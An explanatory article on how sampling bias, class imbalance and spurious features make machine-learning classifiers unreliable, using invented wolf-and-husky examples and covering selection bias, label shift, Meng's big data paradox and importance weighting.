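# Sampling Bias, Class Imbalance and Spurious Features: How Training Data Produce Untrustworthy Classifiers

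## What a classifier learns from a sample, and three ways the sample can mislead it

A classifier is a function that assigns an input, such as a photograph, an X-ray or a sentence, to one of a fixed set of categories. Machine learning builds classifiers from examples instead of hand-written rules. If the examples misrepresent the cases the classifier will be used on, it can score well on test data and still fail on those cases. Three faults in the data can cause this. Sampling bias means that some kinds of case are more likely than others to enter the data set. Class imbalance means that one category is much rarer than another. A spurious feature is a property that goes with a category in the data but is irrelevant to the intended task, such as snow in the background of wolf photographs.

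### Learning by minimizing average loss

The standard framework, which von Luxburg and Schölkopf explain in *Statistical Learning Theory* (2008), starts from training examples $(X_1, Y_1), \dots, (X_n, Y_n)$. Each $X_i$ is an input and each $Y_i$ is its label, the category recorded for it. A feature is any property of the input that a classifier could use, such as the brightness of a pixel, the length of a snout or the presence of a word. A loss function $\ell$ measures how bad a single prediction is. The simplest is the 0-1 loss, which is 0 when the predicted label is correct and 1 when it is wrong. A classifier's risk is its average loss over all the cases that the source of the data could produce, and the aim of learning is to make this risk small.

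Computing the risk would require all the cases, which nobody has. Vapnik's *Principles of Risk Minimization for Learning Theory* describes the usual approach, which is to replace the risk with the average loss on the training examples and choose the function $f$ that minimizes this average.

$$\hat{f} = \underset{f \in \mathcal{F}}{\arg\min}\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell\big(X_i, Y_i, f(X_i)\big)$$

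$\mathcal{F}$ is the set of functions that the chosen kind of model can represent, such as those a neural network can compute with different weights. This procedure is called empirical risk minimization (ERM), or "standard training." Most classifiers produce a probability for each label, and are trained with a loss that penalizes a mistake more when the wrong label was given a higher probability. If the probability of the class of interest is above a decision threshold, the classifier assigns the case to that class.

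The formula contains inputs, labels and a count of errors, but no term for what makes an animal a wolf. Two functions with the same average loss are equally good under ERM, whatever features they use.

### Why a test score covers only the same source

A classifier can reach low loss on its training examples by memorizing them, so practitioners split their data at random, train on one part and measure accuracy on the other. This catches memorization, but Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) point out in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* that randomizing the split also gives both parts the same distribution, meaning the same mix of cases. If the collectors photographed most of their wolves in winter, most of the wolf photos in the test part will be from winter too.

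The theory has the same limit. Vapnik argues that, given enough examples, the average loss on the training examples comes close to the true risk, but his argument assumes that every example is drawn independently from one fixed, unknown distribution. Von Luxburg and Schölkopf call independence a rather strong assumption and give drug discovery as a field that violates it. Laboratory tests of chemical compounds are expensive, so chemists label only a few carefully chosen compounds, which are not a random sample of compounds in general.

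*Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021), a textbook, describes generalization in this technical sense as doing well on more data from the same source, which does not extend to other sources. As evidence, it cites researchers who rebuilt the test sets of CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, two standard collections of labelled images, by following the original procedures. Every model they tested was significantly less accurate on the new images, even though they had matched the original source as closely as they could. The ranking of the models changed much less, and those that did well on the old test set also did well on the new one. On these benchmarks, test scores were therefore decent for comparing models but poor for predicting their accuracy on data from another source.

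### A worked example with 1,000 photographs

Suppose that someone wants a classifier to tell wolves from huskies and collects 1,000 photographs. (The numbers are invented. A well-known experiment with wolves and huskies supplies the theme.)

| | Snow | No snow | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wolves | 450 | 50 | 500 |
| Huskies | 50 | 450 | 500 |
| Total | 500 | 500 | 1,000 |

The rule "snow means wolf" correctly classifies the 450 wolves on snow and the 450 huskies without snow, and misclassifies the other 100 photographs, so its accuracy is 90%. A random test set of 200 would contain about 90, 10, 10 and 90 photographs from the four cells, so the rule would again score about 90%. If the classifier were used where snow and species are unrelated, with 250 of every 1,000 photographs in each cell, the same rule would score 50%, which is no better than random guessing.

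A rule that looks at the shape of the animal and is right 88% of the time in every cell has an average 0-1 loss of 0.12, against 0.10 for the snow rule. ERM, choosing between these two rules, selects the snow rule, even though the shape rule would still be right 88% of the time in the new place. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) traces the use of spurious features to this averaging, and argues that larger models and simple further training do not easily fix the problem.

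Shape is a core feature here, a property relevant to the task as intended, and snow is a spurious one. The snow rule is a shortcut, a decision rule that relies on a spurious feature and works only while that feature is correlated with the label. Geirhos and colleagues define shortcuts by their results, as rules that perform well on standard benchmarks but fail under more challenging conditions, such as real use. They narrow the possible rules to those that fit the training data, then to those that also pass a test on data from the same source, and finally, excluding shortcuts, to those that keep working on systematically different data.

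They trained a small neural network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left, and moons at the top left or bottom right. At least three rules solve this task: the shape of the object, its position, and the number of white pixels, since the moons were smaller. Testing on pictures from the same source can't show which rule the network learned. When the researchers moved the objects to other positions, the network did no better than random guessing, which showed that it had learned position.

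### Accuracy by group, and calibration

Each cell of the table is a group, which contains all examples that share one label and one value of the spurious feature. The two cells of 50 photographs are minority groups, because they are rare and break the usual link between snow and species. The snow rule scores 100% on the other two groups and 0% on the minority groups. A rule's worst-group accuracy is its accuracy on the group where it does worst, which is 0% for the snow rule and 88% for the shape rule. The advantage of this measure over average accuracy is that it does not depend on how many photographs each cell holds.

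Real data show the same gap in a less extreme form. In *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) built a data set called Waterbirds by placing photographs of birds on backgrounds of water or land. Only 56 of its 4,795 training images show waterbirds on land. A network trained by ERM reached 97.3% accuracy on average but 60.0% on the worst group. The same pattern appeared in a task on hair colour in celebrity portraits (94.8% and 41.1%) and in one on whether two sentences agree or contradict each other (82.5% and 65.7%). All three models were overparameterized, meaning large enough to fit every training example perfectly. Even in their worst groups they fit at least 99.9% of the training examples, so the failure appeared only on new examples.

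The usefulness of worst-group accuracy depends on how the groups are defined, because a group that looks uniform in a four-cell table can contain both easy and hard cases. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) changed the mix of bird species inside a minority group of Waterbirds, and the worst-group accuracy of most existing methods dropped notably.

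Calibration, the agreement between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies, measures whether a model's probabilities can be trusted, which accuracy does not. Suppose a model gives every photograph with snow a 90% probability of "wolf" and every other photograph 10%. It is perfectly calibrated on the sample, where 450 of the 500 snow photographs show wolves. In the place where snow and species are unrelated, only half of the snow photographs show wolves, so the 90% is badly overconfident. Even in the original sample, the model is wrong about an entire group despite being well calibrated overall, because it gives each of the 50 wolves without snow a 10% chance of being a wolf.

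### Telling the three faults apart

All three faults can be seen in the same table. Sampling bias appears as a difference between the cells' shares of the sample and their shares of the deployment distribution, the mix of cases the model is used on. Class imbalance appears as unequal totals for the labels. With a spurious feature, the cells that break the pattern linking the feature to the label are nearly empty. Each fault can occur without the others, as the first three rows below show. The cells are in the order wolves on snow, wolves without snow, huskies on snow, huskies without snow.

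| Fault | Sample of 1,000 | Deployment, per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Spurious feature only | 450, 50, 50, 450 | 450, 50, 50, 450 |
| Class imbalance only | 25, 25, 475, 475 | 25, 25, 475, 475 |
| Sampling bias only | 250, 250, 250, 250 | 400, 100, 400, 100 |
| All three | 90, 10, 90, 810 | 250, 250, 250, 250 |

If a spurious feature is the only problem, the snow rule remains 90% accurate in use. The test score is therefore accurate, but the model still misclassifies every wolf on bare ground. Whether those errors matter depends on how important it is to identify those wolves.

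In the second row, snow does not help predict the species. Wolves are the class of interest, and their prevalence, or share of all cases, is 5%. A model that labels every case "husky" is 95% accurate but never identifies a wolf.

In the third row, the sample has equal numbers of wolves and huskies and no link between snow and species, but only half of its photographs have snow, compared with 80% of those in use. Suppose a model is right on 80% of snow photographs and 95% of the rest, whatever the species. Its accuracy is 87.5% in testing and 83% in use. The model is equally accurate on each type of photograph in both settings, but its test score is higher because the sample has too few snow photographs, which are harder to classify.

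In practice the faults overlap and make each other worse. In the last row, nine in ten wolves have snow behind them, as in the original table, but there are now only 100 wolves. A model therefore has only 10 photographs, down from 50, from which to learn what a wolf on bare ground looks like.

*Change is Hard* (Yang et al., 2023) makes similar distinctions. It defines class imbalance as a skew in the labels, which makes a model too confident in the majority class, and "attribute imbalance" as a skew in a feature such as snow. It also covers the case where a feature value is missing from the training data but appears in the test data. But it calls a correlation spurious only if it holds in the training data and not in the test data, and by that definition the first row of the table contains no spurious correlation.

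### Correlations in the world and correlations made by sampling

Steinmann and colleagues (2024), in *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders*, would count that first row as a spurious correlation. They call a correlation spurious when it links the label to a feature that is not relevant to solving the task in the intended way. Such correlations can arise in two ways. World-induced correlations exist before anyone collects data; for example, waterbirds appear on water more often than landbirds do. Sampling-induced correlations come from differences between the world and the data set. In their example, only the pictures of waterbirds carry a photographer's signature.

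The right remedy depends on why snow and wolves are linked in the data. If the link exists only because the collectors photographed their huskies in summer, a more representative sample will remove it. If wolves in fact live where there is more snow, even a perfectly representative sample will reproduce the link, and the model can still learn the shortcut. In many data sets, the link will have both causes. For example, wolves might stand on snow in 70% of real encounters but in 90% of the photographs.

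### What "spurious" means

In statistics, a correlation is spurious if it is not causal but arises by chance or because a third factor drives both variables. Machine-learning researchers rarely use the word that way. Bell and Wang (2026), in *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning*, reviewed 287 papers and found a causal definition in 12. The others objected to a correlation because it would not generalize to unseen data (126 papers), was irrelevant to the task (104), was harmful (80) or was not something a human would use (53). Some papers gave several reasons.

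These criteria disagree about real cases. The tides and the brightness of the night both follow the phase of the moon. Neither causes the other, so a statistician would call their correlation spurious, yet it is stable and a model could predict one from the other fairly well. Bell and Wang observe that researchers who use the generalization criterion seldom say which other data a correlation must hold in, and no correlation holds in all possible data. Ye and colleagues (2024), in *The Clever Hans Mirage*, require a spurious attribute to be "non-predictive" of the label. Steinmann and colleagues object that this excludes a spurious feature that matches the label perfectly in the data. The objection seems right, since a sample in which every wolf stood on snow and no husky did would be worse than the one in the table.

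Spurious features are harder to identify in language. Gardner and colleagues propose that every correlation between a label and a single input feature, such as a word, is spurious, because meaning depends on how words combine. Eisenstein (2022), in *Informativeness and Invariance*, examines this proposal with a toy model. He shows that changing a word that correlates with the label may leave the label unchanged, while changing a word that doesn't correlate with the label may alter it. Nearly all words will correlate with the label to some degree, so he concludes that people need domain knowledge to pick out the correlations that threaten a model's reliability. Joshi, Pan and He (2022), in *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?*, separate features that are irrelevant to the label from features that the label depends on in combination with others. The word "not" in a film review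 is plausibly of the second kind, because a model would misread many reviews if it ignored the word or relied on it alone.

Backgrounds in photographs raise the same problem. Steinmann and colleagues note that if the task were to classify birds by habitat, the water would be the relevant feature and the bird's own features would be spurious. Even when the task is to name the animal, the background can be legitimate evidence. Suppose a fixed camera in one valley photographs animals in the proportions of the original table, and one animal is too blurred to recognize. If blur is equally common in all four cells, a blurred animal on snow is a wolf nine times out of ten, so "wolf" is the best available answer. If someone moves the camera to a valley where both species appear on snow equally often, "wolf" becomes a guess.

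## How samples come to misrepresent the world

How often wolves and snow appear together in a data set depends on where wolves live and on which photographs people took and kept. *Learning and Evaluating Classifiers under Sample Selection Bias* (Zadrozny, 2004) separates these two influences with a selection variable $s$, an idea from econometrics. For every case in the world, $s$ is 1 if the case enters the data and 0 if it does not. Training and testing use only the cases with $s = 1$.

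### The selection formula

Let $P(x,y)$ be the share of all cases that have input $x$ and label $y$, and let $P(s=1 \mid x,y)$ be the chance that such a case enters the data. Their product is the share of all cases that have this input and label and enter the data. Dividing it by $P(s=1)$, the share of all cases that enter, gives the share of the sample with input $x$ and label $y$.

$$P(x,y \mid s=1) = \frac{P(s=1 \mid x,y)\,P(x,y)}{P(s=1)}$$

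A kind of case is therefore overrepresented if its chance of entering the data is above average. Suppose photographers have 10,000 encounters with wolves and huskies, 2,500 for each combination of species and background. They keep 18% of the wolves on snow and of the huskies without snow, because those pictures look right to them, and 2% of the rest. Overall, 10% of encounters enter the data. Wolves on snow make up 25% of encounters but 25% × 18/10 = 45% of photographs, while wolves without snow fall from 25% to 5%. The result is the original table of 450, 50, 50 and 450 photographs, even though snow and species are unrelated among the encounters.

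### What survives each kind of selection

A classifier that outputs probabilities estimates $P(y \mid x)$, the chance of each label given the input. Whether a selected sample gives the right answer depends on what the selection depends on. In the next table, wolves stand on snow in 70% of encounters and huskies in 30%. (These numbers are invented too.)

| Share of encounters kept | Wolves, snow | Wolves, no snow | Huskies, snow | Huskies, no snow | Wolves among snow cases | Snow among wolf cases |
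|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 3,500 | 1,500 | 1,500 | 3,500 | 70% | 70% |
| 10% of every kind | 350 | 150 | 150 | 350 | 70% | 70% |
| 20% with snow, 10% without | 700 | 150 | 300 | 350 | 70% | 82% |
| 20% of wolves, 10% of huskies | 700 | 300 | 150 | 350 | 82% | 70% |
| 20% of wolves on snow, 10% of the rest | 700 | 150 | 150 | 350 | 82% | 82% |

If selection does not depend on the features or the label, the sample is random, and everything learned from it is valid apart from chance error.

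If selection depends only on the features, $P(x)$ changes but $P(y \mid x)$ does not, which is called covariate shift. Cases with the same features are equally likely to enter the sample whatever their label, so the mix of labels among them stays the same. In the table, snow scenes are twice as likely to enter, yet 70% of the animals on snow are still wolves. The overall share of wolves rises from 50% to 57% because snow scenes make up more of the sample.

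Selection that depends only on the label produces label shift. Here wolves are overrepresented, but each species still appears on snow as often as it does in the world, so $P(x \mid y)$ stays the same while $P(y \mid x)$ changes. A model trained on this sample would give an animal on snow an 82% chance of being a wolf, when the true figure is 70%.

When selection depends on features and label together, as in the last row, the sample preserves neither relation. Zadrozny concludes that a classifier cannot learn the right mapping from such a sample alone. Learning it would require additional features that explain the selection, recorded for every case, including those left out of the sample.

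Both of the simpler kinds are easy to find in practice. Fan, Davidson and colleagues, in *An Improved Categorization of Classifier's Sensitivity on Sample Selection Bias*, give direct marketing as an example of selection on features. A company uses customers' recorded characteristics to choose who receives an offer, and it knows the responses of only those customers. The paper's example of selection on the label is an income survey that people with high incomes are less inclined to answer.

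The mix of labels can also change over time. Lipton, Wang and Smola (2018), in *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors*, imagine a model that detects pneumonia on chest X-rays, trained in August when 0.1% of patients have the disease. In January it predicts pneumonia for 5% of patients. They treat this as label shift because diseases cause symptoms. An outbreak makes pneumonia more common but doesn't change how an infected lung looks on an X-ray. When the features cause the label, covariate shift is the more natural assumption.

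Assuming the wrong one can lead to large errors. Suppose that 90% of patients with pneumonia cough and 10% of the others do. At a prevalence of 0.1%, a coughing patient has a 0.9% chance of having pneumonia. At 5% prevalence the chance is 32%, although the disease causes coughing just as often. A model that carried over $P(y \mid x)$ from August would still estimate 0.9%.

*Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (2025) lists seasonal patterns, public health measures, demographic change and new clinical practices as reasons label shift is common in medical tools. Testing for label shift directly requires true labels from before and after deployment, and the later ones are often scarce.

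### When selection on features does harm

Selection on features, which Zadrozny considers the most important kind for classifiers, leaves $P(y \mid x)$ unchanged, but it is harmless only under several conditions. One is that the model's features include every variable that affected the selection. If doctors decide who gets a treatment, a model of its side effects needs the variables the doctors used, even those with no direct influence on side effects.

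The effect of a biased sample also depends on the model. Zadrozny trained four kinds of classifier on Adult, a standard benchmark. For each training set size, she drew 50 unbiased training sets and 50 biased ones, in which people under 30 were nine times as likely to be included as older people. She tested every model on unselected data. For logistic regression, the disadvantage of biased training data shrank as the training sets grew. For a soft-margin support vector machine it did not, and naive Bayes, which assumes that features are independent of each other given the label, got worse with more biased data. Decision trees did very well, which surprised her because her theory had classed them as sensitive to this bias.

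Zadrozny had sorted learning algorithms into those that selection on features affects and those that it does not. Fan and colleagues, including Zadrozny, later corrected this, showing that almost any algorithm can belong to either group, depending on the data. If the functions available to the algorithm include the true relation between features and label, selection on features does no lasting harm. If they don't, the algorithm can only approximate that relation, and the approximation favours the regions with the most examples. For example, suppose a very crude model gives every photograph the same probability of "wolf." The best value is 50% for all encounters in the table but 57% for the sample with extra snow scenes, even though the share of wolves among snow cases is correct.

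A more flexible model can fit one group with less loss of accuracy on others, but it still needs examples from each. Estimates are noisy where the chance of selection is low, and where it is zero there are no examples to estimate from. If the chance of selection is known and above zero everywhere, multiplying each example's loss by an importance weight can make the sample represent the whole population.

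### How selection creates correlations

Selection can also make two unrelated features correlated in a sample. Suppose features A and B are independent and each is present in half of all items, so a quarter of items have both, a quarter have only A, a quarter have only B and a quarter have neither. If a collector keeps only items with at least one of the features, each of the three remaining kinds makes up a third of the collection.

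In the collection, A is present in 2/3 of items, B in 2/3, and both in 1/3. If they were still independent, both would be present in 2/3 × 2/3 = 4/9. The covariance is 1/3 − 4/9 = −1/9, and each feature has a variance of 2/3 × 1/3 = 2/9, so the correlation is

$$\frac{-1/9}{2/9} = -0.5.$$

If a collector keeps only items that have A or B, every item in the collection without A must have B. If B is the label, A becomes a useful predictor of it, and a model trained on the collection can learn a shortcut that doesn't hold elsewhere.

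Joseph Berkson, a physician and statistician at the Mayo Clinic, described this effect in 1946, and it is known as Berkson's bias or collider bias. *Why entanglement?* (2022) simplifies his example to a hospital ward whose patients all have symptoms caused by one of two rare viruses. Patients without the first virus have the second, but avoiding one virus does not cause infection with the other. *Searching for consistent associations with a multi-environment knockoff filter* (2021) describes a university that admits students for their grades or their performance in sport. Grades and sporting performance correlate negatively among admitted students, even if they are independent among applicants. The paper adds that schools with different admission rules produce different false correlations, so a correlation that appears in all of them is more credible.

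McMilin (2022), in *Selection Bias Induced Spurious Correlations in Large Language Models*, looked for the effect in BERT and RoBERTa, two early language models that fill in missing words and were trained partly on Wikipedia. Women's access to resources has grown over time, and mostly people with such access become notable enough for a Wikipedia biography. Gender and date should therefore be linked among the biographies, although they are not linked among people in general. McMilin gave the models simple sentences with a blank for the pronoun, such as one about somebody who was a teenager in 1953, and varied the year from 1801 to 2011. The models assigned more probability to female pronouns as the year increased, with a correlation above 0.75.

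That fits the hypothesis, but old texts may use more male pronouns for other reasons too. McMilin's comparison using Reddit forums is a better control, because RoBERTa's training data included web pages that Reddit users had linked to and BERT's did not. In this test, the sentences named forums instead of years, and the forums were ordered by their share of female commenters. The association with gender was a fifth to a tenth as strong in BERT as in RoBERTa. However, some forum names are gendered, and McMilin calls for more robust tests.

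### Why a larger sample is no cure

More data reduce chance error, but not necessarily selection error. *Statistical Learning from Biased Training Samples* (2019) notes that a large training set can still be unrepresentative. Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, gives an exact formula for how much error remains.

Take a population of $N$ members, $n$ of whom are in the data, and a quantity $G$ with a value for every member, such as 1 for people who vote for a certain candidate and 0 for everyone else. Let $\sigma$ be the standard deviation of $G$ in the population, and $\rho$ the correlation across the population between $G$ and the selection variable $s$. Then

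$$\text{sample mean} - \text{population mean} = \rho \times \sqrt{\frac{N-n}{n}} \times \sigma.$$

The formula follows from writing the sample mean as the population average of $sG$ divided by $f = n/N$, the population average of $s$. Subtracting the population mean of $G$ leaves the covariance of $s$ and $G$, divided by $f$. This covariance is the correlation between $s$ and $G$ multiplied by their standard deviations, and the standard deviation of $s$ is $\sqrt{f(1-f)}$. Dividing this standard deviation by $f$ gives $\sqrt{(1-f)/f}$, which equals the square root in the formula. The derivation assumes that the recorded values are correct, but not that the sampling was random.

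Suppose a data set covers 1% of the population, $\sigma$ is 0.5, as for an evenly split yes-or-no question, and $\rho$ is 0.005. The error is $0.005 \times \sqrt{99} \times 0.5 \approx 0.025$, or 2.5 percentage points. A random sample of about 400 people has a standard error of the same size, since $0.5/\sqrt{400} = 0.025$.

A correlation of 0.005 between people's answers and whether they enter the data can arise from a difference in behaviour that would be hard to notice, such as 1.05% of people on one side of a question entering the data and 0.95% of those on the other. Meng estimated a correlation of about −0.005 for reported Trump votes in a large survey on the 2016 US presidential election. At that size, answers from 1% of eligible voters, about 2.3 million people, would be only as accurate as a random sample of about 400. An analyst who treated the 2.3 million as a random sample would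 be very confident in a wrong estimate, about 76 of the analyst's standard errors from the true value. Meng calls this the big data paradox.

Random sampling avoids the problem by keeping $\rho$ close to zero, at around $1/\sqrt{N}$, which is about 0.00007 for a population of 230 million. Without random sampling, the fraction of the population in the data matters, not the number of people. If $\rho$ is 0.05, even a sample of half the population is no more accurate than a random sample of 400 people. Nobody can calculate $\rho$ from the sample alone, since everyone in it has $s = 1$. Meng could calculate it only because the election revealed the true vote.

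### Average loss is a sample mean

The formula applies to machine learning because ERM minimizes an average loss, which is a sample mean. Let $G$ be the loss of one fixed classifier on each case. If easy cases are more likely to enter the data, $\rho$ is negative and the measured loss is too low. For a classifier that is wrong on 10% of all cases, $\sigma$ is 0.3, and a correlation of −0.005 in a sample of 1% of cases lowers the measured error rate to 8.5%.

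The correlation can also differ between classifiers on the same data. In the earlier example of 10,000 encounters, photographers kept 18% of the expected pairings and 2% of the others. The rule "snow means wolf" is wrong on half of the encounters but on only 10% of the photographs. Here $\rho$ is about −0.27, and the formula gives $-0.27 \times \sqrt{9} \times 0.5 \approx -0.40$, which matches the gap between 10% and 50%. A rule based on the animal's shape, wrong on 12% of every combination, has a $\rho$ of about zero as long as its errors are unrelated to selection, so its measured error is correct. ERM picks the snow rule because its measured error of 10% is lower than the shape rule's 12%, although its true error is 50%.

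Goldman and Tsotsos (2024), in *Statistical Challenges with Dataset Construction*, apply Meng's formula to image classifiers and conclude that test sets of held-out images have little statistical foundation, and that larger ones will not help. They note that even with half of all possible images and a correlation of 0.1, the typical error could be 5 points, no better than with 100 random images. No collection will ever be that large. They also cite a survey of 250,000 people that was no more accurate than a random sample of 10.

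Goldman and Tsotsos make a strong case that theory alone gives no useful limit on the error if nothing is known about how the images were selected. The error could still be small, though, and the fairly stable ranking of models on rebuilt benchmarks suggests that ordinary test sets are still informative. Goldman and Tsotsos limit their claim to uses where someone must show that a failure rate is below a fixed threshold, and they allow an exception for narrow settings. For example, all the X-rays taken at one hospital in a year can serve as a random sample of that hospital's X-rays, provided that they change little from year to year. Extending the result to neighbouring hospitals requires assuming that X-rays there follow the same distribution.

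### Whose pictures enter image collections

Most image collections come from search engines, photographers or both. Goldman and Tsotsos list many ways this distorts the collections. The top results of a search are convenient to collect but may not represent the category. People who volunteer photographs can differ from the population in where they live and how wealthy they are, and photographers may favour sunny days. A collection built from the internet also cannot include images that are not online.

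The best-known test of the consequences is *Gender Shades* (2018), by Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru. They built the Pilot Parliaments Benchmark, a test set of faces that controls for skin type and gender. Goldman and Tsotsos report that gender classifiers did much better on lighter male faces than on darker female ones. The average result on a test set with few darker female faces would have hidden most of that gap. The gap alone does not identify its cause. It could come from too few darker female faces in the training data or from poor lighting in the photographs of those faces, and the two call for different remedies.

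Later datasets control for more conditions. BDD100k, a set of driving videos, covers four locations and a wide range of weather, and PIQ23, a set of portraits, controls for lighting, age, skin tone, gender and distance from the camera. Survey researchers call this quota sampling, in which the collector decides how many cases of each kind to include but does not choose them at random within each kind. It helps reduce bias in the conditions the collector controls, but not in others. The statistician Jerzy Neyman found the same weakness in a non-random sample of Italian towns, which gave unsatisfactory results for variables its designers had not controlled.

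### Labels that exist only for some people

Sometimes the inputs are complete but some labels are missing. A bank learns whether an applicant repays a loan only if it grants the loan, and a hospital learns a test result only for patients it tests. Researchers call these selective labels. They are especially troublesome because the people who made those decisions often knew things that the data do not contain.

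Suppose that 1,000 loan applicants have identical records, but half of them make a good impression at interview. Of that half, 90% would repay, compared with 60% of the others, so the true repayment rate is 75%. Loan officers approve 400 of the first group and 100 of the second. Among these 500 borrowers, 360 + 60 = 420 repay, which is 84%. A model trained only on the borrowers' records and outcomes will predict an 84% chance of repayment for everyone with this record, including the kind of applicant the officers turned away.

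A million more applicants would not change the 84%. *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) explains that the error rate on labelled cases can differ from the true error rate no matter how large the sample is, because the earlier decisions depended on unrecorded factors that also correlate with the outcome. If the bank had recorded the interview impressions, this would be selection on features, and an analyst could correct for it.

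Even then, every kind of applicant would need some chance of approval. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) argues that this assumption is rarely reasonable. If experts agree that certain applicants should obviously be refused, those applicants never receive labels, and an algorithm can learn nothing about them without further assumptions.

Selective labels distort testing as well as training. *Avoiding Biased Clinical Machine Learning Model Performance Estimates* (2022) simulates clinical data in which a patient's chance of having a label depends on how close the patient is to the classifier's decision boundary, where prediction is hardest. In one scenario the hard cases are the most likely to have labels, and in another the easy ones are. If a hospital skips the test for patients whose diagnosis seems doubtful, its labelled records resemble the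 easy scenario, and a classifier tested on them will look more accurate than it is. If doctors order the test mainly when in doubt, the classifier will look less accurate than it is.

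## Correcting a biased sample by weighting

An analyst who knows which kinds of case are underrepresented in a sample can make them count for more in training. Importance weighting does this by multiplying the loss on each example by a weight equal to the share of such cases in deployment divided by their share in the training data. Shimodaira analysed the method for covariate shift in *Improving predictive inference under covariate shift by weighting the log-likelihood function* (2000).

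### Why the weighted average is right

Let $L(x)$ be the average loss of one fixed classifier on cases with input $x$. Under covariate shift, $P(y \mid x)$ is the same in the sample and in deployment, so $L(x)$ is the same too. With the weight $w(x) = p_{\text{deploy}}(x)/p_{\text{train}}(x)$, the expected value of the weighted training loss is

$$\sum_x p_{\text{train}}(x)\,\frac{p_{\text{deploy}}(x)}{p_{\text{train}}(x)}\,L(x) = \sum_x p_{\text{deploy}}(x)\,L(x).$$

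The right-hand side is the risk in deployment, so the weighted training average is an unbiased estimate of that risk. The estimate can be too high or too low in any one sample, but it is correct on average over many samples.

In the earlier sample, where snow scenes were twice as likely to be included, 1,000 of the 1,500 photographs show snow, compared with half of all encounters. Photographs with snow therefore get a weight of 0.50/0.67 = 0.75, and the others get 0.50/0.33 = 1.5. The 700 wolves on snow then count as 525 and the 150 without snow as 225, which makes wolves 750 out of 1,500. Trained with these weights, a crude model that gives every photograph the same probability of "wolf" would output the correct 50% instead of 57%.

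The derivation divides by $p_{\text{train}}(x)$, so every kind of deployment case must have some chance of entering the sample. Statisticians call this condition positivity. Suppose half of the deployment cases have no snow, but the collectors keep only photographs with snow. A classifier that is wrong on 10% of cases with snow and 40% of cases without it has a deployment error of 25%. Each photograph in the sample has a weight of 0.5, so the weighted error is 5%, or 10% if the analyst rescales the weights to average 1. Both figures would be the same if the classifier got every case without snow wrong.

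Even when positivity holds, weights are not always useful. Fan and colleagues showed that selection on features does no lasting harm to a model that can represent the true relation between features and label. Tian (2024) explains why in *Lecture 3*, with an argument that goes back to Shimodaira. For any input, the true label probabilities have the lowest expected log loss, so they are the best prediction for every mix of inputs. Weighting helps when the model is too simple and has to make errors on some inputs, because the weights then determine which ones.

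### Estimating the weights with a second classifier

In practice, nobody knows $p_{\text{train}}$ and $p_{\text{deploy}}$. In *Direct Importance Estimation with Model Selection and Its Application to Covariate Shift*, Sugiyama, Nakajima and colleagues (2007) estimate the ratio directly. They call it naive to estimate both and divide.

Another way to get the ratio is to train a domain classifier, which tells training inputs from deployment inputs and needs no labels from deployment. If it sees equal numbers of both and gives an input probability $d(x)$ of coming from deployment, then

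$$w(x) = \frac{d(x)}{1-d(x)}.$$

Suppose it is given the 1,500 training photographs, 1,000 of them with snow, and 1,500 from deployment, 750 with snow. A photograph with snow comes from deployment with probability 750/1,750, or 43%, which gives a weight of 0.75. For one without snow, the probability is 750/1,250, or 60%, which gives a weight of 1.5. Both weights match those calculated above.

The formula gives exact weights only if the domain classifier's probabilities are exact. Lipton and colleagues object that weights from logistic regression, a common choice of classifier, are not theoretically guaranteed to be correct. Small errors in the probabilities also change the weights greatly for inputs that are rare in training. A probability of 98% gives a weight of 49, while 99% gives a weight of 99.

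The same classifier can test for a shift. If the two sets of inputs have the same distribution, no classifier can do better than chance on held-out examples. In the example, the best rule assigns snow scenes to training and the rest to deployment, and is right 58% of the time. On 3,000 held-out photographs, accuracy would rarely exceed 52% by chance, so 58% would be clear evidence of a shift.

The domain classifier may distinguish the two sets by a difference that doesn't matter, such as a new camera. It can also miss a change in $P(y \mid x)$, because it is not trained on $y$. Near-perfect accuracy is a bad sign for weighting because it means the two sets hardly overlap.

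With images and text, some difference nearly always exists, and much of it has nothing to do with the label. *Latent-Space Importance Weighting under Covariate Shift* (2026) therefore computes weights from a learned summary of the input, which should keep everything relevant to the label and drop the rest. Inputs with the same summary share a weight, so the weights vary less. But the summary may also drop something relevant. *Omitted Variable Bias in Language Models Under Distribution Shift* (2026) points out that this risk is hard to avoid with text, because any method must turn the text into numbers and loses whatever the numbers leave out.

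### The price of unequal weights

Weighting makes the sample less informative. Suppose the original 1,000 photographs must represent a place where all four combinations are equally common.

| | Wolves, snow | Wolves, no snow | Huskies, snow | Huskies, no snow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs | 450 | 50 | 50 | 450 |
| Weight of each | 0.56 | 5 | 5 | 0.56 |
| Weighted count | 250 | 250 | 250 | 250 |

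These weights depend on the species as well as the background, so the analyst must know from another source how common each combination is in deployment. The snow rule misclassifies 100 photographs with a weight of 5 each, so its weighted error is 50%, while the shape rule's stays at 12%. ERM with these weights therefore picks the shape rule.

But half of the total weight now rests on 100 photographs. If the losses are independent and each has variance $\sigma^2$, their weighted average has variance $\sigma^2 \sum w^2 / (\sum w)^2$. An unweighted average of $m$ losses has variance $\sigma^2/m$. Setting the two equal gives the effective sample size:

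$$m = \frac{(\sum w)^2}{\sum w^2} = \frac{1{,}000^2}{900 \times 0.56^2 + 100 \times 5^2} \approx 360.$$

The 1,000 photographs carry about as much information as 360 taken at random in the new place. The sample with all three faults, which had 90, 10, 90 and 810 photographs in its cells, carries about as much as 130. Each of its ten photographs of wolves without snow has a weight of 25.

A common compromise is to raise the weights to a power between 0 and 1. *Handling covariate shift by model averaging* (2026) describes this as trading some of the correction for lower variance. Taking the square root changes the weights in the table to 0.75 and 2.24 and raises the effective sample size from 360 to 800. The snow rule's weighted error is then only 25%, half its true value, but still high enough for ERM to reject the rule. The best exponent varies from case to case, so the paper proposes averaging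 over models with different exponents.

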